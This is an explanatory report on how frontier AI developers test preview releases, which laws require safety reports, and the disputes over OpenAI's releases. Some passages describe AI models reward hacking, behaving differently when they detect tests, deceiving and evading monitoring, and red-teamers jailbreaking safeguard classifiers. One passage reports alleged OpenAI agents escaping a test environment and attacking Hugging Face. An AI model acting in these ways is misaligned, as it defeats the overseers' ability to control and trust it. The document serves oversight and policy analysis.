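# Safety testing and safety reports for preview releases of frontier AI models

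## Release stages, safety tests and safety reports

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, like the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most developers of these models let some outsiders use a new one before its full release, under labels such as "experimental", "preview" or "trusted access". Any such early access is a preview release, whatever its label. Developers also test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and may do so before, during or after the preview release.

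After a first long training run, developers refine the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they typically alternate between further training and testing until the results meet their specifications. Each version they save along the way is called a checkpoint. The tested checkpoint may differ from the one customers later receive, so readers of test results need to know which checkpoint was tested.

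### The stages of a release

Few models pass through every stage below, and the order can vary.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Yes, at once |
| Outside evaluation | A few testers at independent bodies or government institutes | Yes |
| Trusted testing (a restricted preview) | Customers, researchers or security teams that the developer has selected | Yes, user by user |
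| Anonymous public trial | Any visitor to a comparison site, who does not learn the model's name | Yes |
| Experimental or preview access | Any customer who accepts an unfinished product | Yes, with little or no notice |
| General availability | All customers | Yes, usually after notice |
| Publication of the weights | Anyone who downloads the files | No |

Internal use can begin long before any outsider sees the model. Staff may use it to write code, generate training data or evaluate other models, and its errors can spread through that work. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a compromised model could poison the training data of its successors. They count a model as internally deployed whenever a developer uses it for such privileged work, even if customers can use it too, whereas earlier authors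 mostly reserve the term for models that nobody outside the company can use. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), outsiders know far less about how developers make decisions about internal use than about external releases.

Outside evaluators often get access next. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) gives this early access as its example of a staged release, in which experts can examine the model at each stage before more people can use it. The access window is the time an evaluator has with the model before release.

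Trusted testers, like most users at later stages, reach the model through the developer's servers without holding a copy of it. The researcher Toby Shevlane called this structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises his idea as a controlled interface through which the developer can enforce its rules of use, monitor what users do and revoke their access.

In an anonymous trial, members of the public can use a model before its developer has announced it. The best-known site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which shows visitors two answers from unnamed models and asks them to choose the better one. LMArena told its users that codenamed models were pre-release versions, often available there before anywhere else. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a trial can run until the model's rating stabilises,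 which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws the model. Arena then sends the results privately to the developer and removes the model from the site. Even a long trial is not a safety test, because the votes measure which answers people prefer.

The model tested in a trial is also not always the one that customers will get. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before it released Llama 4, and found no guarantee that the version on the public leaderboard matched the one available to customers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competing developer that had entered its own models, but this does not affect the complaint about versions. Arena now requires developers who want a public score before launch to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the planned release, but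 it does not require this for codenamed trials.

Google has changed how it describes the next stage on its developer pages. In March 2025 it offered experimental models to all users of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. It warned users against building finished products on these models and reserved the right to replace one with another without notice. By July 2026 Google defined "experimental" and "preview" separately. It still described experimental models as typically unsuitable for finished products, but it allowed customers to build such products on preview models and promised at least two weeks' notice before retiring a preview model.

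At general availability, the developer declares the model a finished product and opens it to all its customers. It can still retire the model or block users who break the rules. It loses that control if the model's weights, the numbers set by training, are published or leaked, because it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

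### Three kinds of safety test

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could help somebody cause severe harm, most often with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or could automate AI research. In an uplift trial, for example, novices use the model to attempt tasks relevant to a biological weapon, and testers compare their results with those of people who have only ordinary sources. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

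The developer uses the result to apply its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are the levels that trigger stronger protection. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model reached one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. The policy compared this help with what the same people could achieve using the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year.

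A low score means little unless the testers tried hard to bring out the most that the model can do. This effort is called elicitation, and it may involve better prompts, extra tools or further training. METR compared twelve frameworks in March 2025 and found that nine contained capability thresholds but only seven dealt with elicitation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

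Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or harmful behaviour: training a model to refuse, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and vetting of users. A red team tests them by playing the attacker. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers got past them with requests hidden in ciphers and with universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat safeguards across many requests. The developers then used these findings to strengthen their safeguards. Safeguards may still have flaws when a red team finds none, because its success depends on its members, its tools and how many rounds of attack it gets.

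Some tests check whether the model misbehaves even when the user has no malicious intent. Testers might set a programming task with a faulty automatic check and see whether the model solves the task or only makes the check pass, which is known as reward hacking. Other tests look for deception, or for flattery instead of honest answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly identify some tasks as tests and behave differently on them than in ordinary use. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than a failure.

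### The outside evaluators

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures how long and complex a task an AI system can complete on its own. It introduced the idea of the safety framework in 2023. Apollo Research, in London, specialises in studying deception and scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests both dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce.

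Third-party evaluators can also test systems other than the model itself. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and, according to Charnock and colleagues, found several new vulnerabilities. In most cases, each developer decides whether to allow such access. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that only some of the 13 companies they scored let third parties evaluate their models before deployment.

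### The documents

"Safety report" is a general word for any document in which a developer gives a model's safety results. Developers publish several kinds.

The oldest kind of report is the model card. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that buyers, regulators and other developers could compare models on ethical grounds as well as on performance. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) lists its usual contents, including the version and release date, training and evaluation data, performance measures and ethical considerations. The two example cards in the 2018 paper described a smile detector and a detector of abusive text, and cards for frontier models cover far more than those did.

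A system card describes a model and the components around it, such as filters, tools and a chat interface. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system. Developers do not strictly distinguish model cards from system cards, and one company's model card may contain much of what another puts in a system card.

Framework reports compare the test results with the thresholds in the developer's safety framework and state which safeguards apply. Some developers publish them separately, and others include them as a chapter of the system card. Technical reports mainly explain how the developer built the model and how it scores on standard tests, and they vary in how much they cover safety. Developers publish periodic risk reports on a regular schedule rather than with each model release, so these reports can cover models still in internal use. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier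 AI, requires quarterly summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what information about those deployments the summaries must contain.

A document's title is a poor guide to its contents. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. The leading developers did better. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 covered tests for biological risk and red-teaming by several external organisations, and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 included investigations of reward hacking.

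Even when companies publish results, readers often cannot check them. Wan and colleagues found that companies commonly disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks but say little about their methods, often too little for anyone else to repeat the tests. The average score in their transparency index, which also covers subjects such as training data, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may reflect new indicators and a different set of companies, but most companies scored in both years also lost points.

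### GPT-2 and the move to testing before release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights). The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI first published a version about 8% of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. It called this approach staged release and used it to give people time to study each model and its effects before the next one appeared.

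Four research institutions analysed the full model in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious. But by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the model could only delay others' access to such a model. Apart from the partners' early access, OpenAI staged the release by model size rather than by who could use it. Anyone could download each released version, and OpenAI could not recall the downloaded copies.

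MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how most of the industry instead came to test a model, add safeguards and then release it, with red-teaming and system cards as standard practice. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an API, where it could watch for misuse and cut off a user. This control made it easier to justify releasing a strong model, provided that the tests came first and the safeguards worked.

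### Two meanings of "preview", and two reasons for a missing report

Since 2025, "preview" has had two meanings, so the label alone does not show who can use a model. The older meaning is an unfinished product that any customer may try. Google, for example, opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a preview weeks before it published a safety report. The newer meaning is a restricted release of a model that the developer considers dangerous, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, which went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Google was still using the older meaning in July 2026, when it listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview for its ordinary developer customers.

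When a developer opens a preview without publishing a safety report, outsiders cannot tell whether it ran the safety tests. It may not have run them, in which case outsiders are using a model when nobody knows how dangerous it is. Or it may have run them and kept the results private, in which case it may have had good grounds for the release that nobody else can examine. Similarly, if a published report has no section on cyberattacks, readers cannot tell whether the developer tested for them.

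A developer can publish a safety report late even if it tested the model before giving outsiders access. The publication delay, the number of days between first outside access and the safety report's publication, measures only how long outsiders waited for the results. To learn whether testing came before access, a reader needs the test dates and the checkpoint tested, or confirmation from an outside evaluator who had the model at the time.

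## Which early releases the rules cover

The laws on frontier models do not treat previews as a separate category. Whether a preview triggers a legal duty depends on how much computing power went into the model, how large the developer is, who gets access and for what purpose. A developer may therefore have to publish a safety report for a model it calls unfinished, and may have no duty to publish one for a model that thousands of people are already trying under a codename.

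Testing and publishing are also separate duties, and the main rules combine them differently. A duty to test requires the developer to find out how dangerous the model is. A developer that tested little can still meet a duty to publish with a short report, because that duty requires it to disclose only what it found.

| Rule | Must the developer test the model? | Must it publish the results? |
|---|---|---|
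| White House commitments, July 2023 (voluntary) | Yes, before release | Yes, for significant public releases, but with no deadline |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 (voluntary) | Yes, before deployment | Only in general terms, with no report for each model |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Only as far as its own safety framework says so | Yes, before or at deployment |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, if the model poses systemic risk | A full report goes to the regulator, and the public may get a summary |
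| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California |

Three kinds of preview show the limits of what the rules cover: a public "experimental" model that any customer can use, a restricted preview for selected security teams, and an anonymous trial on a comparison site such as Arena.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised internal and external testing before release, and a public report on each significant new model covering its safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial testing results.

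The commitments set a deadline for testing but none for publishing the report. A company that tested a model in March, opened it to the public in April and published the report in June would have met both commitments. The reporting commitment covered only public releases, so it did not apply to restricted previews. Anonymous trials are open to the public, but the commitments did not address unnamed models.

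Where the commitments referred to particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore say it had promised nothing about a new model that only matched a competitor's.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds, and to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to be open about how they carried out these promises, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. The text set no date for reporting on an individual model and did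 not specify whether a preview counted as deployment.

### Which developers owe a report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a deadline and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by counting only the last stage of training.

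Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers need to publish only basic facts, which don't show whether the model is dangerous: a website and a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

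A large developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

The legal term for this document is "transparency report", and a developer may include it in a system card or model card. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or the model escaping its developer's control. A report can therefore satisfy the law without mentioning flattery, bias or most of the harms that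 ordinary users encounter.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. They merged "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, limited the framework requirement to large developers, and required only the lighter report from developers below the revenue limit.

Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for them, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A critic who believes a preview lacked its report can complain to the Attorney General but cannot sue for the penalties.

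### What counts as deployment in California

The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the developer's deployment of a new frontier model or an older one it has substantially modified. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The only exception is access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

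A customer who calls a public experimental model through the developer's API is a third party using it. The definition sets no minimum number of users, does not require payment and has no exemption for unfinished products. The developer's best argument would be that it opened the model to collect feedback, and that collecting feedback is a form of evaluation. Google similarly cited feedback when it defended its "experimental" label in 2025.

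The word "primary" makes that argument hard to defend when customers are writing software or answering real questions with the model. It is even harder to defend if the developer charges for access, or lets customers build finished products on the preview, as Google did by July 2026. Under the ordinary meaning of the words, this release needs a report on its first day.

A preview restricted to selected organisations can still meet the definition, because access for one third party is enough. Whether the exception applies depends on what those organisations do with the model. A security team that searches its own company's software for flaws is using the model. If the same team receives the model to measure how well the model finds flaws, and sends the results back to the developer, the exception probably applies. The exception also covers ordinary pre-release access for METR or the UK AI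 Security Institute.

Many restricted previews serve both purposes, since participants do their own work and also tell the developer how the model behaves. The statute does not specify whether the developer's purpose or the user's counts. A developer that announces a programme to protect important software will struggle to argue later that evaluation was the main aim.

A developer must still report on a dangerous model, but it may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. If a restricted preview of a powerful hacking model counts as a deployment, the developer could heavily redact the report's cybersecurity chapter, but it could not lawfully skip the report.

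Government customers are a partial exception. According to the AGORA copy, the law does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A secrecy clause in such a contract might override the duty to publish for that customer, but not obviously for private companies in the same preview.

A developer has its best claim to the exception when it runs an anonymous trial. It gives the model to Arena to get a rating, and the exception isn't limited to safety evaluation, so a rating based on visitors' preferences can qualify.

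However, visitors have their own purposes, and someone who brings a programming problem to the site and copies the answer has used the model. The claim would weaken if a court looked at the visitors' purposes, or if the developer left the model on the site for publicity long after its rating had stabilised. The statute does not mention comparison sites, but a trial of ordinary length probably requires no transparency report.

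Lawyers advise checking case by case whether a use counts as deployment. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, written for companies' general counsel, recommends identifying every use that may qualify. For a release team, this means writing down the purpose of each early-access programme before it opens.

If a developer substantially changes a model between the preview and the finished product, it must produce a report for the later version as well. SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a change is big enough. Critics therefore have to judge the developer by its own test.

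### The European Union

The EU AI Act links its duties to "placing on the market", which means making a model available on the EU market for the first time. A developer makes a model available when it supplies the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the EU rules cover some models that SB 53 does not.

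Unlike SB 53, the Act itself requires testing. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks found. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies may sign it as a way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories agree to complete a full assessment of systemic risk before they place a model on the market. (The Code also gives 20 business days as an indication of adequate time for most evaluations by outsiders.)

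Signatories record the outcome of the assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report, which the Commission's AI Office must receive by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory that supplies an interim report on time may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The deadline for the assessment itself does not change.

Signatories need to publish a summary of the Model Report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A preview with no public safety report in Europe may therefore be fully compliant, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is, because the AI Office receives the Model Report in confidence.

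A public experimental model offered to customers in the EU is on the market, even if it is free and whatever the developer calls it. The definition does not require an offer to the general public, so a restricted preview probably counts too once the developer supplies the model to selected European companies for their own work. If every participant is outside the EU, the developer has not yet placed the model on the EU market.

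The Act is less clear than California's law on whether it covers anonymous trials. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and a developer could argue that an anonymous trial falls under this exclusion. But the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines that phrase for AI systems, which are finished applications, and gives little guidance on how it applies to a model offered on its own through a voting page. A cautious developer would finish its risk assessment before opening such a trial to European visitors.

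The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its powers to enforce them only a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

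### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it largely along the lines of California's SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. One difference is that companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days normally in California. A company that has decided how to classify its previews under SB 53 can largely use the same classification in New York.

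Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. A release team needs to check the measure's definitions and start date separately, because an exemption in California does not apply in other states.

### The argument that a model is not "frontier"

A developer can also argue that the model itself falls outside the rules. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. The following month Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, added that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass OpenAI's o3 in intelligence.

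Because this argument compares the model with stronger ones, it works only under rules that do the same. The 2023 White House commitments did, since they covered models more powerful than the existing frontier. GPT-4.1 improved on GPT-4o, especially in programming, but it was not the most capable model overall, so OpenAI could reasonably say that the commitments did not cover it. The comparison with o3 slightly favored OpenAI, though, because o3 reached customers two days after GPT-4.1 did.

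The same argument would fail under SB 53, which was not yet law, because the statute's threshold is based on the computing power used in training. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must produce a report even if it already sells a better model. A developer could also build a very capable model with less computing power and not have to produce a report. The EU's 10^25 threshold works in a similar way, although a provider whose model exceeds it can try to persuade the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk.

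OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it used to train GPT-4.1, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model exceeded either threshold. California's legislators foresaw this problem and required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

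OpenAI's reasoning also has a gap as an argument about safety. A model that is weaker overall may still be better at one dangerous task, or its safeguards may be easier to bypass, and the developer can only find out by testing it.

### When a safety framework becomes binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but it doesn't list the tests the developer must run. The framework must describe how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses third parties and reviews the results before deciding to deploy a model. The law therefore requires a biological-weapons test before release, for example, only if the developer has committed to one in its framework.

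A developer's duty to follow its own framework does not depend on the definition of "deploy". A codenamed trial that needs no transparency report could still breach SB 53, for example if the developer skips tests it promised to run before any outsider uses the model. A release team should therefore read its own framework as closely as the statute.

The first public dispute over this duty concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety framework. OpenAI chose this rating as a precaution, and the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model rated High until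 safeguards are in place.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained within days. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both positions. According to the Midas Project, the framework required safeguards to stop a model with High cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

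OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified this in the system card. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The company had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and based this conclusion on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts.

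The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The complaint about timing is the more persuasive of the two. A company may rely on indirect tests if its framework allows them, but if it first explains this in the system card for the disputed model, it looks like it is changing the rule. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) noted before the law took effect, so OpenAI could argue that it had only explained its existing rule.

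SB 53 would excuse a false or misleading statement by OpenAI if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The statute has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework required, and the size of any penalty would depend on how serious the breach was.

OpenAI took on extra obligations by rating the model High without firm evidence. If regulators penalise a company over obligations created by a cautious rating, other companies may prefer to rate their models lower.

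The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By mid-November 2026 there was no public ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The later complaints and California's lawsuit

In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second set of allegations, and this time one of the releases was a preview. OpenAI had published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report based on Fortune's coverage, the framework committed OpenAI to rating each new model from one to three on four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The ratings would determine the safeguards.

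The Midas Project found no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the missing assessment of loss of control received the most attention.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework. It said this framework was the basis of its approach to the most severe risks, while the newer document explained how its practices matched regulatory requirements. In its reported reply, OpenAI did not claim that the June preview was exempt because it was a preview, and it had published a system card for that release.

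OpenAI published material on the disputed risk, loss of control. The contents list of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and evades monitoring, as well as alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. But if the May framework committed OpenAI to giving a rating, test results without one do not fulfil that commitment.

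The two frameworks may not be interchangeable either. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk is a small fraction of that. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also address many lesser harms, but an assessment designed for the higher threshold would not automatically show whether a model poses a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

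California has since sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena at the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

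The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment and misled the public about how closely it supervised the tests. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

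These claims cover models still in the developer's test environment, which the transparency report does not cover because they have not been deployed. SB 53's incident rules might not have supported the case. They treat loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring.

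The fines under the older laws are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Those laws also let the state seek court orders and the surrender of profits. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had made extensive and transparent efforts to address it. No court has ruled on the allegations.

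Two days after the suit, California published recommendations for further legislation. According to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026), they include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. If the legislature enacted them, such standards could require developers to test their models regardless of what each company has promised.

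## Which tests are run before outsiders get access, and when

Until lawmakers set such standards, developers largely choose their own tests. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic run broadly similar tests, but their safety frameworks differ in what triggers an assessment.

### What triggers an assessment

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most specific rule. Before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, Google runs a "critical capability assessment", its full set of tests for dangerous capabilities. It compares the results with Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, and Tracked Capability Levels, which Google added in April 2026, at which the harm would be significant but less than severe. The thresholds cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, and the risks from automated AI research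 and misaligned models.

On a plain reading, a public preview is an external deployment, so the assessment must come first. But a footnote allows Google to skip the assessment for low-risk deployments, such as access for a small number of trusted testers. The company's responsible body must first decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. For a Critical Capability Level, it also needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a particular use.

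Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI cannot deploy a model rated High until safeguards are in place. If a model reaches Critical, the next threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never intends to release the model. This rule works only if OpenAI tests models while it is still developing them.

OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. It had concluded that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was by then revising its rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

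Anthropic has moved furthest from assessing each release. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must produce an extra analysis between reports if it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public, or if it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish. Anthropic still issues system cards with its releases.

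| Developer | Internal use | First outside access | General availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Review before high-risk internal use, if the model has reached a threshold for AI research or misalignment | Full assessment, except for low-risk access | New assessment only if the model has changed enough |
| OpenAI | Safeguards during development, if the model reaches Critical | Safeguards before deployment, if the model reaches High | The same rule |
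| Anthropic | Published analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model is significantly riskier | Published analysis, if the deployment is public and the model is significantly more capable | The same rule, plus a Risk Report every three to six months |

All three developers start safety testing before general availability. OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 preview suggests that the company treats a preview as a deployment.

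Anthropic's wording leaves a gap for restricted previews, because a model that only selected organisations can use may not count as publicly deployed. The rule for internal models might apply instead, but it covers only misalignment and automated research. A restricted model that could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore require no extra analysis under either rule. California's SB 53 would probably still require a report on it.

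### From checkpoint to decision

A developer first has to choose which checkpoint to test. Waiting for the final version leaves little time before the release, but testing an earlier one may produce results for a model that no customer will use.

According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google ran its full set of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on an earlier, similar version of the model. Outside testers also worked on an earlier version. Google then compared the final version with the earlier one, found no material change in capability, and ran a limited number of extra weapons-related tests as a precaution.

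For later versions of a model, the developer decides between a full and a shortened assessment. Google makes this decision after a round of post-training, the refinement that follows the first long training run. It looks at the new version's origin, size, input and output types, and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. A full reassessment is necessary only if Google finds meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Benchmarks can help detect such a change, but Google must use judgement to decide whether it could undermine those reasons.

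The tests range from automatic scoring to long sessions with experts. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google used multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry and repeated them with the answers reordered to reduce the effects of luck and answer position. Its specialists also asked open-ended questions and checked the answers for anything that would help an attacker. In the red-team exercises, experts worked through an attack scenario stage by stage and compared the model's help with what a person could find using only the internet.

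Google tested Gemini 3 Pro's cybersecurity skills with practical challenges at the level of an experienced professional. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the test, which left little room to measure further progress. It solved none of the 13 challenges in the second version from start to finish.

Such scores depend on elicitation. Google tries to test the systems that people are likely to build with a model as well as the model alone, so it adds scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and gives the model more computing power for each answer. It makes an exception for AI research, where it also relies on evidence of how much its models speed up its own work, because it does not expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into such research than it does.

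Even an experienced developer can leave basic techniques out of its tests. In a review of its first year under the policy, still on its website (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, or best-of-N sampling, which keeps the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. Under its earlier policy, testers were supposed to use 1% of computing power for elicitation, but since 2024 they have had to match the effort they expect from real attackers.

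Safeguards need separate tests because a capability test should bring out everything the model can do, while a safeguard test should show whether an attacker can reach those abilities in the version users will get. Google uses automated tests, red-teaming and an analysis of likely attackers. It also considers how many people will have access, and whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections. The number of users is relevant to a small preview, but the comparison with competitors is more questionable, because one company's poor safeguards can become a reason for another to accept more risk.

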